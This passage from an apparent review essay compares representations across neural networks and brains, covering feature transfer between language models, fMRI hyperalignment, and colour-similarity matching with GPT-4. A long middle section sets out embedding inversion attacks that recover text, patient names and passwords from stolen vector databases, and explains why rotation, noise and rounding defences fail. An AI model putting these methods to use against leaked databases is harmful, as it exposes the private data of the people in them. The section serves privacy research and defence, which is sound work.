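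Reusing a part can also work worse than starting afresh. In another experiment, Marincat took a group whose members could all see the whole problem and retrained it on a new set of instructions. The group got 17% of three-step problems right when it started with its old layers for writing and reading messages, even though training could adjust them, and 86% when those layers were reset to random values. The experiment covered only one group and one new task, and it reused the layers within that group rather than moving them to another model. But an engineer who initialises a new system with a borrowed component runs a similar risk.

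### Features that only one model has

If findings about one model carry over to others, interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, takes much less work. Researchers could find features in a small model and look for them in a large one, or test a probe that detects false statements on several models without collecting new examples for each. Chen and colleagues' saving on autoencoders is a modest example.

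A transferred autoencoder has no more independent directions than the small model had, so it covers only part of the larger model's space and can't represent the larger model's new abilities. These may matter more than what does transfer, since people often study a larger model because it can do things that smaller ones can't.

Bello and colleagues' framework has the same limit. Suppose the universal list has three entries, x, y and z, and the small model keeps x and y while the large one keeps all three. The best map from the small model to the large one can recover x and y exactly but can only estimate z from them. If z is usually about half of x, a least-squares fit will fill in x/2 and look fairly accurate. A good fit can therefore make the small model appear to have a feature it lacks, and the estimate will fail on the inputs where z is far from x/2.

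To see which features survive transfer, Chen and colleagues had another language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the subject, for example from a list of fruit to a list of animals. They labelled a feature of the small GPT-2 model structural if it responded to every version and semantic if it responded only to some. They then measured how closely each feature's contribution to the next word matched before and after transfer. Structural features mostly transferred well, while semantic features split into a group that transferred very well and a group that hardly transferred at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mainly for more specific meanings and handle grammar and layout much as smaller models do. This is only a suggestion, because the labels are rough and the measure is a correlation.

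What a map leaves unexplained also has sources other than new features. Some of it is error from fitting on too little data. Some is information that both models have but a linear map can't translate, as in the Ministral pairs, where a non-linear map restored most of the lost accuracy. Some is variation that would appear between two training runs of the same model. A sensible check would be to fit the same kind of map between two such runs and measure how much it leaves unexplained.

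The size of the remainder is a poor guide to its importance, as the attention caches showed. It's more informative to remove the remainder and measure the effect on the model, and the last column of the stitching table comes close to that test. When the larger Gemma model's vectors passed through the smaller model's space and back, its loss rose by 13%, so the round trip removed something the model used. The rise in loss doesn't identify what was removed. For that, Chen and colleagues point to crosscoders, sparse autoencoders trained on two models at once, which researchers can use to list the features that appear in only one of them.

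## Recovering text and facts from another model's vectors

A vector database stores embeddings of documents, such as emails or medical notes, so that a program can search them by meaning. Researchers in the transfer experiments could run both models, but a thief who copies a company's database may get only the vectors, without the documents or any information about which encoder produced them. The thief can still run a different encoder. If a map carries the stolen vectors into that encoder's space, tools built for that encoder may extract some of what the documents said.

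The map may misplace a vector slightly, and even a correctly placed vector may not determine its text. Researchers first studied whether vectors determine their text, using encoders they could run.

### Guessing a text and correcting the guess

Embedding inversion means reconstructing a text, or facts about it, from its embedding. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, did this with a method called Vec2Text. (Vec2vec is a different tool that turns vectors into other vectors.) They assumed an attacker who can run the encoder on any text. For one encoder, GTR, they trained a language model on five million passages to write a text from its embedding. A second model receives this guess, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings, and writes a better guess. The program embeds the new guess and repeats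 the correction.

One of their examples is a sentence about the painter Nabo Gass, born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen.

| Guess | Cosine with target | Birth date | Birthplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.85 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen |
| Second | 0.99 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland |
| Third | 0.99 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen |

The third guess lacked only a comma, which the fourth restored. The next table shows how often Vec2Text recovered a text exactly. (A text of 32 tokens is a sentence or two.)

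| Encoder and length of text | First guess | 50 corrections | 50 corrections, keeping several candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR, 32 tokens | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| OpenAI's ada-002, 32 tokens | 0% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| OpenAI's ada-002, about 81 tokens | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

Longer texts are much harder to recover exactly, but the reconstructions of the 81-token texts still got most of the words right. Their F1 score was 84 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of the original's words that appear in the reconstruction with the share of the reconstruction's words that appear in the original, ignoring order.)

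The corrections depend on running the encoder. When Morris and colleagues trained a version that couldn't embed its own guesses, it recovered 4.2% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, compared with 52.0% for a version that could.

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the experiments using the published models. They reproduced the main figures, with 94% exact recovery for GTR and 8.1% for the longer OpenAI texts. They couldn't check the 60.9% figure because the model that produced it isn't public. The published OpenAI model, trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, recovered less than 5% of the 32-token texts, so an inverter can fail on short texts if it was trained on longer ones.

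They also got lower scores on several unfamiliar kinds of text. For biomedical texts, the BLEU score was 8.6 instead of the original 22.8. BLEU measures shared runs of words on a scale of 0 to 100. They suspect that the original experiments used different versions of the model and smaller samples.

### Inversion with fewer pairs and queries

Vec2Text needs a new model, trained on millions of new examples, for every encoder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) avoids this with a method called ZSinvert. An ordinary language model proposes ways to continue a text, and the program keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target vector. A second language model then combines several rough reconstructions into one. This second model was trained on reconstructions from a single encoder, but it also improved those from three others.

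On 32-token web passages, ZSinvert's F1 scores were between 50 and 60 for the four encoders. That is well below Vec2Text's best results, but the reconstructions often keep the main facts. One passage said that removing a 45-foot tree costs around $450. The reconstruction had both numbers right but added advice that having a large tree removed "pays".

ZSinvert still has to run the encoder that produced the target vector. *ALGEN* (2025), by Chen, Xu and Bjerva, instead needs some leaked texts with their vectors. The attacker trains a generator on 150,000 public sentences to turn their own encoder's vectors back into text. They then use ordinary least squares on the leaked pairs to fit a linear map from the unknown encoder's space to their own. This map can stretch distances, so its success is not evidence that the two spaces are nearly isometric.

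With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN scored 38 to 46 on Rouge-L across six encoders, including two of OpenAI's. Rouge-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, on a scale of 0 to 100. The generator scored only 54 on vectors from its own encoder, so much of the error comes from the generator rather than the map. Vec2Text scored below 20 when trained on the same number of pairs.

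Chen and colleagues also claim that one pair is enough for a partially successful attack, because it gives a Rouge-L of about 10. This seems too generous. If the one known vector is v and its partner is a, the smallest map that fits them sends any other vector x to

((x · v) / (v · v)) a

Every text therefore maps to a point on the same line, so the generator has at most one number to distinguish one text from another. Random vectors scored 7, so a score of 10 is weak evidence that the attack recovered anything about a particular text. With 30 pairs, the score passed 20.

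### Facts from translated vectors

Jha and colleagues tried to extract content without using any pairs or running the source encoder. They translated the vectors with vec2vec, then treated the results as if the known encoder had produced them. They tested this on the tweets (labelled with 19 topics) and patient records (labelled with 2,673 disease descriptions) from their retrieval experiments, and on 50 emails from Enron, a defunct energy company.

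For each tweet, they picked the topic whose name the known encoder placed closest to the translated vector. For patient records, they picked the ten closest diseases and counted a success if at least one was right. The table gives the range of success rates for the 14 translations between unrelated encoders.

| Vectors used | Tweets | Patient records |
|---|---|---|
| Source encoder's, untranslated | 4–22% | 3–20% |
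| Translated | 24–37% | 9–36% |
| Known encoder's own | 24–34% | 76–100% |

For tweets, translation didn't reduce accuracy by this measure, and sometimes the translated vectors scored higher than the known encoder's own vectors. Translation can't add information about a tweet, so the measure must be fairly crude. Accuracy also had little room to fall, because the method picked a wrong topic for most tweets even with the encoder's own vectors.

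The patient records are a better test, and on them translated vectors did much worse than the target model's own. For example, the success rate was 19% for vectors translated from Granite to GTR, compared with 88% for GTR's own vectors. Both translations into E5 from encoders of a different family did no better than the untranslated vectors. Translating the records among GTE, E5 and Stella, whose raw vectors already match, made the results worse in all six cases.

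Jha and colleagues used ZSinvert to reconstruct text from the translated vectors, then used GPT-4o to judge whether each reconstruction leaked "any information" about the original. For the best pairs of encoders, GPT-4o found leaks for 80% of emails and 67% of tweets. ZSinvert reconstructed an email headed "Enron Bashing on Frontline" as emails discussing an "NROn" employee's complaint to the public, and an email telling John about some trades as future transactions that may await "John G".

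Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 the same question about Enron emails reconstructed from untranslated vectors, and the answer was yes for 82% to 92% of them. By this measure, the best translations lose little. But the question is lenient, and a reconstruction can pass if only its general subject is right. Many business emails are about meetings, trades or expenses, so a reconstruction of one email might sometimes pass as a leak of another. Jha and colleagues don't report checking reconstructions against the wrong emails to see how often this happens. With only 50 emails, a figure of 80% is also uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way.

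### Near misses on names and numbers

The guesses about Nabo Gass show that even a small error in position can change a fact. In GTR's space, a sentence with the wrong birthday and town had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the target, and one that also had the year wrong by 20 had 0.85. On Wikipedia text, vec2vec's translations into that space from unrelated encoders had average cosine similarities of only 0.74 to 0.82 with the correct vectors, so a translated vector can be farther from the true sentence than a false sentence is.

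The true sentence may still be closer to the translated vector than the false one, because the error may point in some other direction. Retrieval from Wikipedia worked well despite these errors, but most of the wrong candidates were on other topics, and Jha and colleagues didn't test candidates that differed only in a name or a date. Retrieval was much worse for patient records, which resemble one another more.

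Even with untranslated vectors, names can come out slightly wrong. Morris and colleagues tested Vec2Text on short clinical notes where other researchers had inserted fake patient names. It recovered 89% of the full names but reproduced only 26% of the notes exactly, and in one note "Rhona Arntson" became "Rhona Arpson". A thief can't tell from the text alone which names are wrong. Someone with the source encoder could embed the reconstruction and compare it with the stolen vector, but a thief who has only a translator can't make that check.

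### Text that the decoder supplies

A language model that turns vectors into text has learned what texts usually look like, so it can fill gaps with plausible guesses. ZSinvert's last step shows how much these guesses can contribute. The model that combines the rough reconstructions never receives the target vector, yet for GTR it raised the F1 score for overlap with the original wording from 32 to 54. But the average cosine similarity between the texts' vectors and the target fell from 0.94 to 0.87.

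Guessing may also explain part of a recent result on commercial encoders. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained Vec2Text models for encoders from OpenAI and Mistral and tested them on texts of 60 to 80 characters. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the method recovered 47% of health instructions, 25% of general instructions, 14% of Wikipedia passages and 10% of code snippets exactly, ignoring capitalization. Many health questions follow a pattern such as "What are the symptoms of…", so the decoder may need little from the vector beyond the name of the disease.

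Elaasar and Lopes acknowledge that they can't separate what the vector contributed from what the decoder had already learned. One way to do so would be to give the decoder a vector from a different text, or no vector, and measure how much the score falls.

Content that a language model couldn't guess is better evidence. The fake names in the clinical notes are one example, since nothing about an infant's breathing tube suggests the name Arntson. Passwords are another. Seputis and colleagues embedded some from a 2015 leak and applied Vec2Text without further training. With OpenAI's encoder, it recovered 36% of the easy passwords exactly, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. With GTR, it recovered none. Embeddings can evidently preserve exact strings with no clear meaning, but the recovery rate varies a lot with the encoder, or with the inverter built for it.

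### What no map can restore

If the source encoder gives two texts the same vector, every map sends them to the same place, and no later program can determine which text was encoded. An encoder that ignores capital letters, for example, gives "Polish" and "polish" the same vector. Most of the encoders that Jha and colleagues used accept at most 512 tokens. If the software cuts off longer texts at that limit, as is common, the rest of the document has no effect on the vector.

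A vector can store far more bits than a short text needs. GTR's 768 numbers take up 24,576 bits at 32 bits each, while 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 need only about 480 bits. Morris and colleagues found no evidence that different texts with nearly identical embeddings were a problem. But training doesn't require an encoder to preserve exact wording. It rewards placing texts with similar meanings close together, which may even lead the encoder to discard differences in wording.

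ZSinvert's F1 score stayed around 50 for texts of 16 to 128 tokens, whereas Vec2Text's exact recovery fell steeply as texts got longer. But recovering about half the words is much easier than recovering the exact text, and many of those words are common ones such as "the". None of these experiments tested documents of several pages.

Translation also has to preserve information in a form the known encoder's tools can use. This is harder when the subject matter is unfamiliar, as with the patient records, or when the database is small, as when vec2vec failed with 10,000 vectors.

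### The encoder stays hidden

A collection of embeddings doesn't determine the weights of the encoder that produced them. For instance, swapping two neurons changes the weights but not the output.

A successful translator lets the thief estimate the vector that the unknown encoder would produce for a new sentence. Since vec2vec learns maps in both directions, the thief could embed the sentence with the known encoder and translate the result into the unknown encoder's space. The estimate is only as good as the translation, which is known to work mainly on ordinary text. The translator gives no access to the unknown encoder's inner layers, and the stored vectors don't show how a chatbot that searches the database would answer a question.

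### A secret rotation

Suppose a company multiplies every vector by a secret orthogonal matrix R before storing it and does the same to each search query. Searches return the same results because R preserves every distance and dot product. A thief who feeds the rotated vectors into an inverter built for the original encoder will get nonsense, so the rotation might look like encryption.

But the thief can still learn whatever the distances reveal, such as which documents are near-duplicates and which form groups. A thief who knows what one document says can also guess the subject of its nearest neighbours, which is probably the same.

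Leaked pairs expose the rotation itself. If the thief knows which encoder the company used and has 768 linearly independent texts with their stored vectors, the Procrustes calculation gives R exactly in 768 dimensions. ALGEN wouldn't even need to find R. If its least-squares map for the original vectors is W, its map for the rotated ones is RᵀW, and

(vR)(RᵀW) = vW

so the text generator receives the same vector as before.

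Without pairs, the thief faces an unusually easy version of the problem that pair-free methods address, because a rotation preserves distances exactly, whereas distances in two different encoders match only roughly. Dar's linear method already works between different encoders, with about 26,000 vectors from each. The thief would still need enough vectors, some idea of what kind of text they came from, and a set of points without symmetries. None of these experiments attacked a secretly rotated database, so the amount of data needed is unknown, but I wouldn't rely on a rotation to protect anything sensitive.

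### Noise and rounding

Adding random noise to vectors changes the distances between them. Morris and colleagues added an independent random number, typically of size λ, to each coordinate of GTR's vectors. They measured retrieval by nDCG, which is 1 when a search puts the most relevant documents first and 0 when it finds none of them. Zhang and colleagues later tested ZSinvert at the same noise levels. The second column assumes vectors of length 1.

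| Noise λ | Cosine with clean vector | Retrieval, nDCG | Vec2Text, BLEU | ZSinvert, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.302 | 80.4 | 54.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.9996 | 0.302 | 72.3 | 52.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.296 | 10.3 | 53.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 32.2 |

Against Vec2Text, noise of 0.01 looks like an excellent defence, since it ruins reconstruction and costs retrieval only about 2%. Against ZSinvert it does nothing. Noise of 0.1 lowers ZSinvert's score but makes the database useless for search. (The remaining F1 of 32 may owe a good deal to common words.)

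Noise of 0.01 leaves much of the information in a vector recoverable because it is spread over many directions. It moves the vector by about 0.28 in total (0.01 × √768), but only by about 0.01 along any one direction. The sentences about Nabo Gass with the right and wrong birthdays had a cosine of 0.99, so their vectors are about 0.14 apart. To end up closer to the wrong birthday's vector than to the right one's, the noisy vector would have to move 0.07 in that direction, seven times the typical amount. The noise therefore disrupts Vec2Text, which was trained only on clean vectors, without erasing the difference between the two dates. An attacker who can embed both versions could still tell which is right.

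Rounding is simpler to apply. Seputis and colleagues stored each coordinate in 8 bits. On five datasets, retrieval barely changed, while Vec2Text's BLEU scores fell from 36–63 to 16–27. But they used an inverter trained on unrounded vectors. Each rounded vector still takes up 6,144 bits, far more than a short text needs, so an inverter trained on rounded vectors might well recover much of what was lost.

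Chen and colleagues examined several defences against ALGEN and report that none was effective, including added noise, differential privacy (noise calibrated to limit what any one record reveals) and a watermark that applies a linear transformation to every vector. Search works only if the vectors of similar documents stay close together, and attackers can use the same closeness, so a defence that preserves retrieval probably can't hide a document's topic. It may still hide exact names and wording from some attacks. Morris and colleagues recommend protecting embeddings as carefully as the text they came from.

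## Comparisons with human judgements and brain recordings

Fodor and Lepore's original complaint concerned people as well as neural networks. The methods for comparing networks also work on people, because they need only a list of numbers for each input or a table of distances between inputs. A brain scanner can provide the lists, and we can get the distances by asking people how similar pairs of inputs look.

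### Rotating brains into a common space

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, a sign of neural activity, in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. The responses of 500 voxels at one moment form a vector of 500 numbers. But a voxel in one person's brain has no exact counterpart in another's. The usual remedy, anatomical alignment, adjusts each brain's image to fit a standard atlas. This lines up large regions but not the fine patterns within them.

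Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2011), in *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space*, treated the remaining mismatch as a rotation. They scanned 21 people watching *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and took a reading every three seconds from the ventral temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects and faces. Everyone sees the same scene at the same point in the film, so each reading is a paired example. Their method, hyperalignment, solves the Procrustes problem many times over:

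1. Rotate the second person's responses onto the first person's.
2. Rotate the third person's responses onto the average of the first two, and continue through the group.
3. Rotate everyone onto the resulting average and compute a new average.
4. Rotate everyone onto the new average and keep each person's matrix.

They fitted these matrices on one half of the film and tested them on the other. A person's responses to an 18-second segment counted as correctly identified if they correlated better with the other viewers' average for that segment than with the average for any of more than 1,000 other segments. The viewers also looked at still pictures, either of faces and objects or of animals. For these, Haxby and colleagues fitted the matrices on the whole film, then trained a classifier on some people's responses and tested it on another person's.

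| Task | Guessing | Anatomical alignment | Hyperalignment | Classifier trained on the same person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film segments | under 1% | 32.0% | 70.6% | not possible |
| Seven kinds of face and object | 14.3% | 44.6% | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Six animal species | 16.7% | 37.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |

After rotation, other people's responses were as useful for training a classifier as the person's own, though the classifier trained on others had data from several people. *Enhanced hyperalignment via spatial prior information* also reports that aligning people by their responses roughly doubles accuracy on film segments.

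Haxby and colleagues chose voxels whose responses to the film were similar across people, so these results describe the parts of the region that people have most in common. The matrices also had to be fitted on a varied stimulus. When the researchers used the still pictures instead, the common space worked for those pictures but not for the film. Responses to seven categories of picture vary in only a few directions, too few to determine the whole map.

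Reducing the common space to 35 dimensions barely affected accuracy, but that may be because the tests were coarse. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* applied hyperalignment to responses to natural scenes and found that people share far more dimensions than the few strongest ones.

In *Hyperalignment*, Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020) point out that the matrices preserve the distances between each person's response patterns. The method therefore can't make two people's distances agree if they didn't already. But identifying a film segment doesn't require very close agreement, just as retrieval didn't in the experiments with text.

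### Matching brains that saw different pictures

Hyperalignment requires all participants to see the same things. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) looked for rotations between the brain responses of people who had seen different photographs. They used existing fMRI recordings from eight people, who each saw up to 10,000 photographs, with up to three viewings of each. Most photographs were shown to only one person. They fitted the rotations using only these, and tested them on 515 photographs that all eight people had seen.

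Brain responses to a single viewing of a photograph are very noisy. When Marcos-Manchón and colleagues used a person's response to one viewing to find the same person's response to another viewing of that photograph, the correct match ranked first among the 515 candidates only 7% of the time. They therefore trained an encoder for each person on that person's recordings alone. It gives more weight to voxels that respond consistently and reduces about 85,000 voxels to 128 numbers. A small network, trained contrastively with repeated viewings of a photograph as positive pairs, then refines these numbers. With the full encoder, the correct match ranked first 82% of the time.

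To match two people's embeddings, they used Dar's linear method but forced every map to be exactly orthogonal. The outcome depends on the random starting clusters, so they computed ten candidate maps for each of the 56 ordered pairs of people. They then chose between the candidates without using any shared photographs. If the maps are right, going from person 1 to person 2 and on to person 3 should give the same result as going directly from person 1 to person 3. They measured the agreement between the two routes, A and B, as

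tr(AᵀB) / 128

which is 1 for identical rotations and close to 0 for unrelated ones, and looked for the combination of candidates with the highest average agreement over all triples of people. Wrong maps could also agree with one another in principle, but independent mistakes rarely would. The search found the same combination in 63 of 100 runs, and the other combinations it found worked about equally well.

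Finally, they merged the 56 maps into one rotation per person, which moves that person's embeddings into a shared space. The table shows how well one person's response to a photograph identified another person's response to the same photograph.

| Method | Shared photographs used for fitting | Right photograph first | Average rank of 515 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map or encoder | none | 0.7% | 189 |
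| Gromov-Wasserstein matching | the 515 test photographs, unpaired | 46.5% | 81 |
| Converting responses to a vision model's features | none | 48.0% | 5.5 |
| Pairwise rotations | none | 78.0% | 2.7 |
| Rotations into one shared space | none | 82% | 2.1 |
| Rotation fitted on pairs | up to 485 | 88.2% | 1.7 |
| Linear map fitted on pairs, with a penalty on large entries | up to 485 | 88.6% | 1.6 |

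Randomly shuffling the photographs' identities would produce a result as good as the shared space's less than once in 10,000 shuffles, on average. The embeddings also preserved some detail about the responses themselves. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues trained a program to predict one person's voxel responses from that person's embeddings, then gave it another person's rotated embeddings. Its predictions correlated with the actual responses at 0.35 on average, compared with 0.43 for embeddings from the same person.

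The last two rows of the table are the best evidence about shape. A map that could stretch did barely better than a rotation, so the linear relation between two people's embeddings is mostly a rotation. The distances agree less well, with a correlation of 0.63 between people. Noise must account for some of the shortfall, since the correlation between two single viewings by the same person was only 0.53. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues accept that good retrieval doesn't establish near-isometry and that they would need to test distances directly.

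### The encoder's share of the agreement

All eight encoders had the same design and training objective, which could account for some of the agreement. Going by Chen and colleagues' argument about text encoders, contrastive training by itself may tend to make short distances agree. Here, distances from two viewings by the same person correlated at 0.53 with the contrastive step and 0.23 without it. Some of that gain presumably came from removing noise rather than from imposing a particular geometry.

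Processing people's responses can increase the agreement between their distances without improving the match. When Marcos-Manchón and colleagues converted everyone's responses into one vision model's features, the correlation between people's distances rose to 0.73, but retrieval was much worse than with the rotations.

However, the encoders can't have learned which photographs correspond, because each was trained on one person's recordings. Distances also correlated between people at 0.39 before any encoder was applied. Giving each person an encoder of a different design would help separate the brain's contribution from the encoder's. The photographs came from a single collection, so the eight people saw similar mixtures of subject matter, like the two halves of Natural Questions in the text experiments.

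A rotation worked less well between brains and artificial networks. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues fitted maps from DINOv2's vectors to each person's embeddings, using the photographs that person had seen. The right photograph came first 51% of the time with a penalised linear map but only 24% with the nearest equivalent of a rotation between spaces of different widths. DINOv2 evidently captures much of what people's visual responses distinguish, but with different distances. (Some of the loss may come from the difference in width.)

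### Matching colours without labels

In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) used similarity judgements to study how colours look to people, which brain recordings don't show. They recruited people online and kept data from 426 with typical colour vision and 257 who were colour-blind, probably nearly all of them red-green colour-blind. Participants saw two coloured circles for a quarter of a second and rated how different they were on an eight-point scale.

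The 93 colours make 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself, and no participant rated more than 162 pairs. Kawakita and colleagues therefore compared groups rather than individuals. Each group's data consisted of 75 ratings from each of 128 people, or about two ratings per pair. For each group, they gave every colour a position in a 20-dimensional space so that the distances between colours predicted the group's ratings as well as possible.

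They then applied Gromov-Wasserstein matching to two groups' distances, with no information about which colour was which. They ran it 200 times with different settings and starting points and kept the matching with the smallest mismatch between the two sets of distances. The table gives averages over 20 random choices of groups.

| Groups | Right colour first | In the top three | In the top five |
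|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Guessing | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

When the first guess was wrong for two groups with typical vision, the right colour was usually among the next few guesses, so most mistakes were probably between similar shades.

Matching typical groups with colour-blind ones almost completely failed, although in one example the two groups' distances correlated at 0.66. Reds and greens were close together in the colour-blind group's space, which disrupts the matching but leaves much of the arrangement intact. In Kawakita and colleagues' simulations, two sets of distances with a correlation of about 0.7 could match almost perfectly or no better than chance, depending on where they differed.

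Noise can also look like a difference in structure. In *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, Bosten and Franklin (2025) argue that noisier ratings from the younger children could explain the small differences Moriguchi and colleagues found between children's and adults' colour judgements. Noise is unlikely to explain the colour-blind result, because the colour-blind groups matched one another slightly better than the typical groups did. However, the two populations used different labels for the eight points of the scale and saw the circles in slightly different positions, which may have contributed a little.

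None of this shows that any two individuals match. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that testing individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each person.

### People and language models

In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) compared the same human ratings with those of two language models, GPT-3.5 and an early version of GPT-4. They modelled their prompt on one from *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024). Their prompt named each colour by its hex code, a string that specifies amounts of red, green and blue, and asked for a rating from 0 to 7. They averaged five ratings for each pair.

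For comparison, they computed distances directly from red, green and blue (RGB) values and from LAB, a colour space designed so that distances reflect how different two colours look to people. The table compares the distances from each source with the judgements of people with typical colour vision.

| Source of distances | Rank correlation with people | Colours matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
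| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |

GPT-4's correlation is only slightly higher than LAB's, but its colours match people's far better. So GPT-4 can't simply have calculated distances from the codes in either of these standard ways. It probably learned how people compare colours from what people have written about colour.

The human distances compared with GPT-4's were averages over all 426 participants, with about 16 people rating each pair of colours, so they were much less noisy than those of the 128-person groups. The difference between 91% and 51% therefore does not show that people resemble GPT-4 more than they resemble one another.

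The comparison also used GPT-4's written ratings rather than its internal vectors, which Kawakita and colleagues could not access. It therefore shows that GPT-4 can reproduce human colour judgements, but not that its inner layers arrange colours in the same way.

Colours may be unusually easy to match. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* applied the same method to people's visual judgements and verbal descriptions of materials, and found that they matched at the level of broad categories but not individual items.

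### Matched similarities and matched experience

Similarity structure alone is often enough to tell which of the 93 colour samples a point stands for, or at least to narrow it to a few shades. The hexagon of colours had twelve equally good matchings, but people's judgements of 93 colours don't seem to have that kind of symmetry. This might seem to rule out an inverted spectrum, since swapped colours would match badly.

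A perfect match without labels doesn't show that two people experience colours the same way, because the asymmetry that makes the match possible can come from the choice of samples. Suppose the hues lie on a perfect circle and we both rate the differences between three of them. I experience them at 0, 10 and 40 degrees, but you experience their mirror images, at 0, −10 and −40 degrees. The gaps are 10, 30 and 40 degrees for both of us, so our ratings are identical. Because the gaps are all different, matching without labels pairs every sample correctly, even though two of the three colours look different to you than they do to me. To exclude this possibility, we would have to show that the space of colour experience itself has no symmetry, and even that might not be enough if *The scrambling theorem* is right.

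Kawakita and colleagues treat a match as a necessary condition for sameness of experience, not as proof of it. They use language models as a warning, because GPT-4 matches people well and they don't conclude from this that it experiences colour. Some press coverage was less careful, and *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, an article on the philosophy website IAI, objects to the claim that a match proves sameness of experience.

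Kawakita and colleagues also conjecture that people whose structures don't match must have different experiences. That would make the colour-blind result more informative than the successful matches, but this inference assumes that the ratings reflect experience. When rating colours, people may also draw on what they know about them, such as which ones count as warm. Bosten and Franklin doubt that judgements like those in Moriguchi and colleagues' study reveal anything about the qualities of colour experience.
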